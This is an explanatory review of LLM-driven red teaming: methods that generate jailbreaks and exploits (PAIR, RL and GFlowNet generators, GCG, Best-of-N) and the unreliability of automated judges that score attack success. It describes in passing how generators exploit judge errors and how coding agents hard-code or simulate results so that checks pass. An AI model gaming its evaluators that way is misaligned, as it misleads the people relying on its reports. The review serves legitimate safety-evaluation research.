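# The safety and reliability of LLM-generated attacks in security research

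## What is an LLM attack generator, and how does it work?

An attack generator is a large language model (LLM), or an agent built on one, that writes attacks on a target. An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and build them into products that read email, browse the web or write code. Red teaming means attacking such a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. At first, people wrote test prompts for language models one at a time, which was expensive and limited how many failures they could find. Since 2022, researchers have had language models do more and more of this writing.

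Some generators write inputs that make another model misbehave. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Other generators write exploits, which are programs or inputs that trigger a flaw in ordinary software. A proof of concept (PoC) is an exploit written only to show that someone could trigger the flaw.

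The set-up has three parts. The generator writes the attack. The target is the model, application or program under attack. The judge decides whether the attack succeeded. It may be a person, a list of phrases, a small classifier or another LLM with written instructions. The judge is called an oracle when its decision rests on an observable fact outside the generator's control, such as a secret value that only a successful intruder could have read.

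One model can fill the roles of generator, target and judge. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, used GPT-4o for all three. They had it write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, unchanged, against a target that answered with some randomness. Many attacks clustered near a success rate of zero while others spread over higher rates, and a single try could easily have put an attack in the wrong group. The usual summary of such a run is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or goals that the judge counts as achieved. Freenor and colleagues computed it over attempts. Other researchers compute it over attack goals and count a goal as achieved when any one of many attempts succeeds, which can give a far higher number for the same target.

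In most designs, the judge's verdicts also determine which attacks are kept or which behaviours training reinforces. The generator therefore optimises for whatever the judge measures, and for harm only to the extent that the judge measures it. To assess a design, it helps to know what signal guides the generator and what besides a real attack could produce that signal.

### Sampling, filtering and refining

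The modern line of work starts with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). A generator wrote many questions, a target model answered them, and a classifier flagged the answers it scored as offensive. The generator and target were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the classifier was a smaller version trained to recognise offensive replies in dialogue. In the simplest variant, the generator received no feedback on its questions. The team prompted it with the heading of a list of questions and sampled half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew a reply that the classifier counted as offensive.

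Pure sampling involves no optimisation, so it produces questions the generator was already likely to write. If no question had produced a harmful reply, Perez and colleagues would therefore have claimed evidence of low risk only for the kind of question they had sampled. They also warned that the classifier could miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones, and that a flawed classifier should be used only to find candidates for further checking.

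They then fed the verdicts back in three ways. One variant placed successful questions in the generator's prompt as examples, favouring those with high offensiveness scores. Another fine-tuned the generator on its own successful questions. The last used reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely; here the reward was higher when the classifier judged the reply more likely to be offensive. RL raised the share of questions that drew an offensive reply to over 40%. But 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible", because the generator had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. The target did respond badly to those questions, but the 40% rate mostly reflects one weakness found repeatedly.

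Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, worked on a single prompt at a time instead of a large pool. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), looks for a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the response that the target gives to P. It runs as a loop:

1. The generator, under instructions that describe the goal and a style of persuasion, writes a candidate prompt.
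2. The target answers it, without any memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge scores the prompt and the answer together as a jailbreak or not.
4. If the score is zero, the prompt, the answer and the score go back to the generator, which writes an assessment of what to improve and then a new prompt.

PAIR's instructions come in three versions, based on logical appeal, an appeal to authority, and role-play. The method needs no access to the target's internals. Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations in parallel for each goal, with at most three rounds in each, so no goal took more than 90 queries. Of the 100 harmful goals, the judge counted 88% as achieved against Vicuna, an open model, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2, and none against Claude 2.1.

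The loop stops at the first answer that the judge accepts. This saves queries, but it also gives a fallible judge up to 90 chances per goal to end the search by wrongly accepting an answer. The design can produce misleading successes in two other ways. The generator can soften the request from round to round until complying with it is no longer much of a failure. The targets in these experiments also produced at most 150 tokens (word fragments) per answer, so the judge could accept an answer that began by complying, with no way to tell whether the rest would have been useful.

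### Training a generator on the judge's verdict

PAIR starts afresh for every goal. A trained generator pays the cost in advance and afterwards writes attacks directly. In the standard form of the training problem, the generator learns to maximise

expected judge score − λ × (distance from the original language model).

The judge score is usually a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's reply is harmful. The distance term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the generator for moving away from ordinary text, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the generator may find high-scoring strings that no person would write.

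The choice of judge affects which attacks a generator learns to produce. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier generators were trained against content-safety classifiers, and that such a generator may end up eliciting only profanity even though the classifier can detect other kinds of harm. These classifiers are also trained on few examples of harms such as data theft or malware. The NVIDIA team instead had one LLM write a scoring rubric for each attack goal and another apply it. The reward was low for output that contained no readable attack, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed, and high for one that succeeded. In one variant, the target also served as the judge during training, so any defect in that model could affect both its reply and its verdict on the reply.

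The final test makes the experiment more informative than many. Padmakumar and colleagues held back a set of goals from training and scored the generator's attacks on them using garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. The generator had never trained against garak's detectors, but it still did better than the same model without the training. If it had only learned the errors of its training judge, there would be no particular reason to expect it to improve under a different check, although garak's detectors can also make errors.

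After RL generators appeared in papers, companies began using them in their routine work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using one on a browser agent that the company had already released. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a generator it trained by self-play against a collection of defending models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

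### Training for variety

The "invisible" questions are an example of a general problem. A generator that has to maximise its expected score does best by finding the highest-scoring prompt and writing it every time. Researchers call this mode collapse. It defeats the purpose of red teaming, because a developer can block that one prompt but learns nothing about the others.

One remedy is to reward the generator for variety as well as success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first uses a language model to list attack goals, then trains a separate generator to achieve each of them. OpenAI built the reward from moderation models and rule-based checks. The variety of the attacks therefore depends partly on which goals the language model lists.

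Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, changed the objective itself. They trained the generator as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often, and the weaker prompt should still appear. The reward of a prompt x is a product,

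R(x) = toxicity(x)^(1/β) × naturalness(x)^(1/γ),

where toxicity is a geometric average of the classifier's scores for the target's replies, naturalness is the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model, and β and γ set how much each factor counts. Training minimises the square of log Z + log p(x) − log R(x), in which p(x) is the generator's probability of writing x and Z is an estimate of the total reward over all prompts. When that quantity is zero everywhere, p(x) equals R(x)/Z, as the definition requires.

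The generator is sensitive to the balance between the two factors. Lee and colleagues expect that too much weight on toxicity will make it drift to what they call "spurious modes" of the classifier, regions of text that score high for no good reason. If naturalness has too much weight, the generator writes natural-sounding prompts that don't work as attacks. To reduce this sensitivity, they added a second stage that keeps every prompt that passes a threshold on both factors and trains a fresh copy of the original model on those prompts, weighting them equally.

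Two years later, *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same problem. Toxicity classifiers give gibberish a score of perhaps 0.2 to 0.3, more or less at random, and a generator trained on that reward can settle into producing gibberish. *Stable-GFlowNet* compares prompts in pairs, so that Z cancels out and training no longer depends on a poor estimate of it. It ignores pairs whose rewards differ too little to be meaningful, and it sets the reward to zero for any prompt whose least probable words are too improbable. The number of distinct attacks rose from 17 with the older GFlowNet to 134, at a success rate of 92%. This kind of filter removes gibberish, but it cannot remove a fluent prompt whose reply the classifier scores wrongly.

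An attack generator's measured results depend partly on its judge, as an experiment in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to attack a Gemma model in English and Turkish. They sent each attack five times and counted it as successful if the average toxicity score exceeded 0.5. Fine-tuning on example attacks alone gave a success rate of 0.08, and the GFlowNet and smoothing stages raised it to 0.79. The researchers then changed only the safety classifier that served as judge. With the new judge, the English attacks succeeded less often and varied more, while the Turkish attacks succeeded more often and varied less. Since nothing else changed, the differences came from the judge, through either the attacks the generator learned or the way they were scored.

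Most of the sample attacks that Ozcam and colleagues print are also plain, undisguised requests for something harmful. The generator may therefore have learned which topics the target fails to refuse, more than how to get around a refusal. That would be worth knowing about the target, but it is a different finding from the one the word "attack" suggests.

Quality-diversity search looks for varied attacks without training the generator. Rainbow Teaming (2024) keeps a grid with attack styles along one axis and topics along the other, and has an LLM mutate stored prompts to fill the cells with stronger ones. Kwon and colleagues object that such methods struggle to find the most harmful attacks because they depend on how well an unmodified LLM follows instructions. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues,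 2025) uses a related evolutionary search over six categories of failure. It sets minimums for the diversity of the prompts and for the share of categories in which at least one prompt exceeds the detector's threshold. Wei, Chen and colleagues report finding 47 validated vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 12 found by human experts and 23 by AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, under the same query budget.

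Coverage and diversity requirements improve on raw success counts, but a search can also meet them without finding a wide range of real attacks. Under Wei and colleagues' formula, one flagged prompt per category gives full coverage, so one detector error per category would too. Ozcam's team and Padmakumar's both measure diversity by how far apart prompts lie in a numerical representation of their meaning, but two prompts can lie far apart and still exploit the same weakness.

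### Writing and repairing an exploit

When the target is software, the generator is usually a coding agent, meaning an LLM with tools to read files, write programs and run them. It reads the source code, perhaps with a description of the suspected flaw, writes a PoC and runs it. It reads the error message or crash report, fixes the PoC and tries again until a check passes.

The signal in this loop is an event on a computer, such as a crash, a new file or a specific line of output. This is more reliable than a model's opinion of a piece of text, provided that only the flaw could have caused the event. However, a coding agent writes the program that produces this evidence, and it can write one that does so without exploiting the flaw. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a test of LLM-written Java exploits on 20 entries from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVEs), lists hard-coded results and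 simulated vulnerabilities among the common errors of its agent.

### Attacks that no language model writes

Two well-known methods produce jailbreaks without any LLM as author, and they make a useful comparison.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues append a string of tokens to a harmful request and optimise that string with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG needs an open model whose internals it can read. At each step, it uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output, to list promising replacements for every token in the string. It then tests a random batch of these replacements and keeps the best one. The resulting string is usually unreadable.

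This optimisation minimises the loss −log p(opening), where p(opening) is the probability that the target begins its answer with an affirmative phrase, and it uses no judge. Zou and colleagues expected a model that has begun to comply to continue. But if the objective covered only the first word, a string instructing the model to forget the question and tell a joke would achieve a very low loss, so they required the opening to restate the harmful request. This makes a low loss a better sign of a harmful answer, but not a guarantee, because the model can still produce the required opening and then give a useless answer.

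GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. Zou and colleagues also found that strings optimised on open models worked on closed ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Chao and colleagues later transferred GCG strings from Vicuna, they measured success rates of 57% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. The two papers used different model versions and judges, so neither result refutes the other, but a transfer rate measured in one set-up is evidently a poor guide to the rate in another.

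Best-of-N jailbreaking is simpler still. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and made variants by randomly scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding typing noise. They sent variants of each request until the target gave a harmful reply or the count reached 10,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, and with 78% when sent up to 10,000 variants of each. GPT-4o complied with 50% when sent 100 variants per request, for about nine dollars.

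Hughes and colleagues investigated why random changes to a request, such as capitalizing letters, can produce a harmful reply. Sending the plain request 500 times did much worse than sending 500 variants, so the changes matter. But when they resent a variant that had succeeded once, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. They attribute the method's success to the variance that the changes add to the input, rather than to any particular kind of change. They also fitted a power law to the results of the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast success at 10,000. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law.

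Random noise serves as a control for any attack an LLM writes. Suppose a generator succeeds after 90 attempts with a story about a novelist and a chemist. We can't tell how much the story contributed unless random noise fails against the same target in the same number of attempts.

### Four ways a result can mislead

A generator can produce a *false success*, in which the judge counts an attack as successful even though the target didn't do what the attack was meant to make it do. The scoring rule in early work on GCG made this possible. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful whenever the reply contained none of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", so a reply of gibberish would count as a success. A coding agent also produces a false success when it simulates a vulnerability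 and then exploits the simulation.

An attack can succeed for a reason other than the one the researcher credits. This error is hard to notice because the target did produce the harmful text, as anyone reading the transcript would agree. LLM-written attacks are prone to it because they are readable and often come with a rationale, which PAIR's generator writes at every round. GCG's strings are less likely to mislead in this way because they are usually unreadable. A developer who believes that role-play caused the failure will train the model against role-play, when the target may have been failing because of the topic, or on one attempt in five regardless of the framing.

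Another kind of failure *hides a weakness*. A run can find nothing because the generator used only one kind of attack, because the budget ran out, or because the judge missed a successful attack. The phrase list can also hide a weakness, because it scores a complete and dangerous answer as a refusal if the word "illegal" occurs anywhere in it. A generator with safety training may refuse to write attacks, which is why Ozcam and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs to weaken that training. Too small a budget can also mislead. A tester who sent each plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet only once would have reported a nearly perfect defence. Perez and colleagues thought missed failures were worse than false alarms, which seems right for a safety test because a false alarm at least leaves a transcript that someone can check.

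The remaining case is a *real flaw of no practical consequence*. Wei and colleagues validated 47 vulnerabilities but rated only 21 of them as highly severe. Hughes and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if it gave any relevant information, even if incomplete, because small fragments can still help someone who means harm. That rule is defensible, but it counts a fragment the same as a full set of instructions. Deployment also matters. Lee and colleagues note that simple filters easily catch unnatural prompts, so an unreadable string may defeat a bare model but never reach the same model inside a product. In software, the corresponding case is a crash that only someone who already controls the machine could cause.

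## When a judge says that an attack on a model worked, did it?

Most published attack success rates are averages of an automated judge's verdicts, because reading thousands of replies takes too long. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the success criterion it stands in for. The criterion is a rule that determines, for any prompt and reply, whether the reply is the behaviour the researchers wanted to elicit. If the rule comes from a company's policy, the correct verdict is the one an expert on that policy would give. Researchers can seldom get an expert's verdict on every reply, so they treat the judge's verdicts as if they were the expert's.

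The criterion for a successful attack can be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, and the resulting success rate would still have nothing to do with safety. A judge can also apply a reasonable criterion badly. This error is easier to study, because people can label a sample of the replies and compare their labels with the judge's.

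### From judge errors to a success rate

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly flags. Suppose that a share a of all attempts truly succeeded. The judge flags a fraction TPR of those, and a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − a. On average, the measured rate is therefore

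ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Two equally weak targets can get different measured attack success rates (ASR) even when the judge is right 80% of the time on each. In this example, half of the attacks on each target truly succeed (a = 0.5). The first target hedges its replies, so the judge flags 76% of its real failures to refuse and 16% of its harmless replies, which gives a measured ASR of 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. The second target writes more bluntly, so the judge flags 90% and 30%, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. A results table would show the second target as 14 points weaker, although the whole difference comes from the judge. Reporting the judge's 80% accuracy would not reveal this, because accuracy combines missed failures and false alarms into one number.

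Shifts of this size are realistic. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that the share of harmful replies a judge missed rose by up to 0.24 after minor changes that left the replies just as harmful.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For both targets this gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, which is the true rate. But the error rates have to be measured on the same targets and attacks as the ASR. If a researcher measured them on the first target and applied them to the second, the estimate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 0.73, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

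The correction works best for accurate judges, where it matters least, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. If a judge guesses at random, the two rates are equal and the formula divides by zero. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, each percentage point of error in the measured ASR becomes ten points of error in the estimate of a.

False successes matter most when the target is strong. Suppose that only 1% of attempts truly succeed, and that the judge catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured ASR is then 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and only 16% of the flagged replies are real successes. This share, called the judge's precision, falls as real successes become rarer, even if the judge doesn't change.

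Running more prompts reduces the noise in a measured attack success rate but not the judge's bias. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) points out that the usual test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, which makes the measured rate noisy. With 100 prompts and a true rate of one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Using 400 prompts would halve it.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) shows how far judges can differ on the same replies. Gao gave four judges 596 replies that people had already labelled for HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, which its developers trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. Gao reports precision, true positive rate (TPR) and accuracy, from which one can calculate the attack success rate (ASR) each judge would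 have produced.

| Judge | Precision | True positive rate | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human labellers | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A paper that used the smallest Qwen model as its judge could have reported that the target was nearly unbreakable, even though people found harm in almost half of the same replies. The judges' results may differ partly because Gao did not tune the instructions for each model. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench built this set of replies to validate it.

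Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier, lowering its 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but it barely lowers Qwen2.5-7B's 8%. ASR times precision is the share of all attempts that the judge correctly flagged as successes. That share equals TPR × a, so one must still divide by TPR to recover a. Multiplying by precision removes the false successes but, as Gao notes, doesn't correct for the missed ones, so it can never raise a rate.

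### Judges near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most extensive human check of judges on attack output. The researchers suspected that judges do well in validation because developers test them on ordinary replies, which differ from the replies that attacks produce. An adversarial prompt can distort the target's prose. A judge tuned on one model's replies is then used on another model's, which differ in style. Difficulty also varies by topic, since subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

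The team used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to test five attacks on four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. One attack sent the plain request and sampled several answers. The others were GCG; GCG-REINFORCE, a variant that uses a judge's score to help optimise GCG's string; Best-of-N (BoN), which adds random typing noise to the request; and PAIR.

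A judge from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, scored every reply between 0 and 1. People then labelled only the replies that scored above 0.5, using a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted anything from 3 upwards as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers through a commercial service for another 4,272. The team reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

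Four other judges then classified the labelled replies: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For each pairing of target and attack, the team kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, 2,746 in all, so that chance accuracy would be 50%. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time when the target was Llama-3.1-8B and 58% when it was the larger Gemma.

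Moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" didn't help. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful reply higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Llama's replies, JailJudge's area ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

These figures seem to contradict Gao, who measured 90% accuracy for the same HarmBench classifier. As the team argue, changes in style may explain some of the difference, but the way they selected replies must explain some of it too. Most attack attempts end in a plain refusal, which nearly any judge classifies correctly, and StrongREJECT's filter removed those before labelling began. One judge had already rated all the remaining replies harmful, so they probably include many that similar judges would also get wrong.

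Suppose an attack run produces 1,000 replies. Of these, 900 are plain refusals, which the judge always labels correctly. The other 100 are doubtful, and half of them are real successes. The judge guesses on these and gets half right, so its overall accuracy is 95%. It flags 50 replies as successes, but 25 of those are failures, and it misses 25 real successes. These errors happen to cancel, so the reported ASR of 5% is correct. That is enough for a developer who needs only the overall rate, but a developer who plans to fix the target by studying the successful attacks would be studying failures half the time.

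"Near chance" therefore describes how well these judges sort replies that another judge has already flagged, not their accuracy over a whole run, and one can't use this sample's error rates in the formula for a. The finding is still directly relevant to ASRs, because an ASR counts flagged replies.

### What the correction did to Best-of-N

The usual scoring rule counts a best-of-N (BoN) goal as achieved if the judge flags even one reply, and there may be thousands. If the judge had a false positive rate of only 1% per reply and its errors were independent, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares BoN, GCG and plain requests, and reports that BoN had the highest attack success rate before correction but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision.

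This is good evidence that the raw ranking was unreliable, but weaker evidence that BoN is a poor attack. Multiplying by precision suits a search that stops at its first flagged reply. If that reply is a false alarm at attempt 3, the correction counts the goal as a failure, even though a tester who kept going might have found a real success at attempt 300.

Because the labellers saw only flagged replies, the correction also omits every success that StrongREJECT's judge missed. If the judge missed more successes under GCG than under BoN, for instance because GCG's strings made the replies look odd, the corrected ranking could be wrong too.

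The labels lead to a different error. The team labeled replies by whether the target complied, so a reply counted as harmful even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. Their corrected rates therefore measure how often the target complied. Those rates may still overestimate how often an attacker would get something usable, even though they omit missed successes.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It gives the total as 6,642 labels in most places and 6,442 in one; the two batches add up to 6,642. More seriously, it describes 1,437 replies as harmful ("78%") and 5,205 as harmless ("22%"), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The paper also says that the number of replies falls as the harm score rises, which suggests that only 22% were harmful. If so, almost four in five of the flagged replies were false successes, rather than about one in five. The abstract of *A Coin Flip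 for Safety* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the total of 6,642 but doesn't give the split.

PAIR is the only one of the five attacks that uses a language model to write the prompts, so its results are the most relevant to LLM-generated attacks, but the paper reports few of them. The comparison in which BoN fell from first to last excluded PAIR, and the paper's text gives no judge accuracy or corrected success rate for PAIR alone. The team labelled at least 105 replies for each combination of attack and target, or at least 420 for PAIR.

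They also class PAIR, along with GCG and plain requests, as an attack that works without feedback from a judge. That is true of GCG, but PAIR's generator revises each prompt based on the judge's score, as the same paper describes. This feedback would probably push PAIR towards prompts that exploit the judge, as it could with GCG-REINFORCE. The near-chance results make this a serious concern for LLM-written attacks, but they don't measure how large the effect is.

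The team thought that later replies in an attack might be more clearly harmful, and therefore easier to judge, but human ratings stayed roughly flat. This suggests that these attacks get the target to stop refusing but do little to make its answers worse after that. The filter may have contributed to this pattern, because it would have removed the early refusals that would otherwise have shown an attack making progress.

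### More flagged replies, more judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply is real with probability q, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of N flagged replies is real is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q = 0.3, the chance that the attack has worked is 30% after one flagged reply, 83% after five, and 97% after ten.

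However, the replies are probably not independent, because they answer the same request, come from the same target and go to the same judge. If the judge mistakes fictional violence for instructions, it will do so in all ten replies. Suppose that for half of the goals every flagged reply is a false alarm, and for the other half each flagged reply is a real success with probability 0.6. The average probability is still 0.3, but ten flagged replies give only a 50% chance of a real success on a randomly chosen goal, and collecting a hundred would not raise it. The team's results suggest this kind of clustering, since the judges' accuracy varied considerably from one harmful behaviour to another. PAIR adds to the problem because it develops each prompt from the previous one.

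Using several judges runs into the same difficulty. A majority vote of three judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 90% of the time if their errors were independent. To see whether agreement means correctness, the team computed a concordance score for each reply. If a share p of the judges call it harmful, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 when they all agree and 0 when they split evenly. On several behaviours the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

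Another test measured a judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges had misclassified. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% on the whole set to 17% on these replies. Two others fell from 59% to 30% and from 51% to 23%. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. The 971 replies that at most one judge classified correctly now form a test set of hard cases called JudgeStressTest.

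The team also ranked the 100 behaviours by the judges' average accuracy and kept the 41 with the highest accuracy as a benchmark called ReliableBench. This raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline listed as 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a caption.

A benchmark like this reduces disputes over scoring, but three in ten verdicts are still wrong, and it keeps only the behaviours that judges find easy. If subtle propaganda is excluded because it is hard to judge, a good result on ReliableBench doesn't measure a target's weakness to it. The same labels were used to choose the 41 behaviours and to measure the improvement, which tends to make the improvement look larger than it is.

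### Changing the judge in a scanner

Companies that test their own models often use an off-the-shelf scanner with a built-in judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how replacing only the judge affects the reports of garak, the scanner that Padmakumar and colleagues used. About 82% of garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain words.

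The Fujitsu team ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and GPT-5-mini, three times each, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompt and reply. They set the targets to answer with as little randomness as possible. In the diagnostic phase, garak's default judges and a general model, Grok-4.1, scored the same replies. For each category the team computed the disagreement rate

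D = (number of replies on which the two judges differ) / (number of replies).

They called a category unstable if D exceeded 0.05, and 22 of the 25 were unstable. In six categories, the two judges disagreed on more than half of the replies. The disagreement rate was 0.013 for an attack that asks the target to continue a text and 0.97 for one that gives it misleading claims.

Because disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, the team had GPT-5.2 check each reply in the unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The team told it to identify the goal of the attack, inspect the content of the reply and only then decide, and warned it that a reply that starts with an apology isn't a refusal if the requested information follows. Garak's default judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies, and Grok-4.1 agreed with it on 89%.

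The paper calls these percentages accuracy, but they measure agreement with another language model. Erez and colleagues checked the verifier against one person, the paper's first author, on 200 replies and found 93% agreement. If that holds for the whole set, Grok-4.1 would agree with a person between 82% and 96% of the time, depending on whether the two models make the same mistakes. The default judges are probably worse than Grok-4.1, though the size of the gap is less certain than the two headline figures suggest.

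For each category, the team also drew a band around the ASR as wide as the judge's disagreement with the verifier. These bands reached 33 percentage points in either direction. They are close to a worst case because they assume that all the errors are in the same direction, whereas in practice some false successes will cancel some missed ones.

Grok-4.1 was the best judge overall, but Garak's fixed rules did better in four of the 22 unstable categories. On Tree of Attacks (TAP), which like PAIR has a language model write and refine its prompts, Grok-4.1 agreed with the verifier on only 75% of replies, compared with 82% for the default judge, 85% for GPT-4o, and 94% for the smaller Phi-4. So a judge's average over many attacks is a poor guide to how it handles LLM-written ones. A majority vote of the three models also reached 94% on TAP, though across all categories it did slightly worse than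 Grok-4.1 alone.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions of success. Garak's default judge for the misleading claims agreed with the verifier on 2% of replies, far below what guessing would normally produce. Either it flagged nearly every reply when almost no attacks had succeeded, or the two judges applied different definitions. Chouldechova and colleagues would call the second case a problem with the criterion, which adjusting for the judge's error rate cannot fix.

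Adding Grok-4.1 to every category cost $5.25 per scan, but replacing only the few default judges where the switch helped most raised agreement from 72% to 82% for 15 cents. Agreement peaked at just under 90% after 17 replacements, then fell slightly because the remaining default judges were better than their replacements.

### Replies that sound harmful but contain nothing useful

A judge can correctly report that a target complied even when the answer is useless. According to Gao, StrongREJECT drew attention to this in 2024 by showing that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning that the target didn't refuse but gave little real content. The benchmark's judge was an attempt to score such replies properly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* later found that replies flagged by a fine-tuned version of this judge were hard to classify.

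*Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks how to write hate mail to a public figure and adds an adversarial string. The chatbot cheerfully agrees and advises the user to look for invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Any judge that only checks for a refusal would count this as a successful attack, and so would one that looks for a willing tone and numbered steps.

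A person would notice at once that this example is absurd, but a false chemistry recipe is much harder to spot, both for people and for judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that a large share of supposed jailbreaks were invented or practically useless. The judges in that work responded more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge. Such a judge rewards a generator for menacing prose, even if the prose contains no information.

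Panfilov and colleagues (2025), whom *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites, describe what they call strategic dishonesty. The target writes a deceptive answer that sounds harmful, and the safety classifier labels it harmful. The attack appears to have worked, and in one sense it did, because the target did not refuse, but the instructions the attacker received are faulty.

Whether such a reply counts as a successful attack depends on the claim. A deceptive answer is a failure of the target if the developer requires the model to refuse openly, but it is a false success if the claim is that an attacker could obtain dangerous knowledge. Human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* count it as harmful because their labels measure compliance. If a study reports only "jailbroken", readers have to guess which claim it supports.

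A developer also shouldn't take much comfort from a useless answer before finding out why it was useless. If the target lacks the knowledge, no other prompt can reveal it, but if the target has the knowledge and gave a false answer, a slightly different attack might get a true one. The reply may look the same in both cases, so a judge that sees only the reply can't tell them apart.

Some defences can make it harder to judge whether an attack worked. Circuit Breakers, for example, trains a model to produce meaningless text when a conversation turns to unsafe content. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would count this text as one, even though the defence had worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test such defences, but its team expect that they could confuse judges further.

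### When a judge is good enough

There is decent evidence that automated judges can work. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier matched the majority verdict of three human labellers 90% of the time. Erez and colleagues' verifier agreed with its human checker on 93% of 200 replies, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.85 out of a possible 1. The verifier wrongly flagged ten replies and missed four, so its ASR on that sample was only 3 points above the human one. *Judge Reliability Harness*, by a RAND team (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), cites earlier work in which language models approached human-level agreement when grading open-ended text, but lists sensitivity to wording and a preference for longer answers among the known problems.

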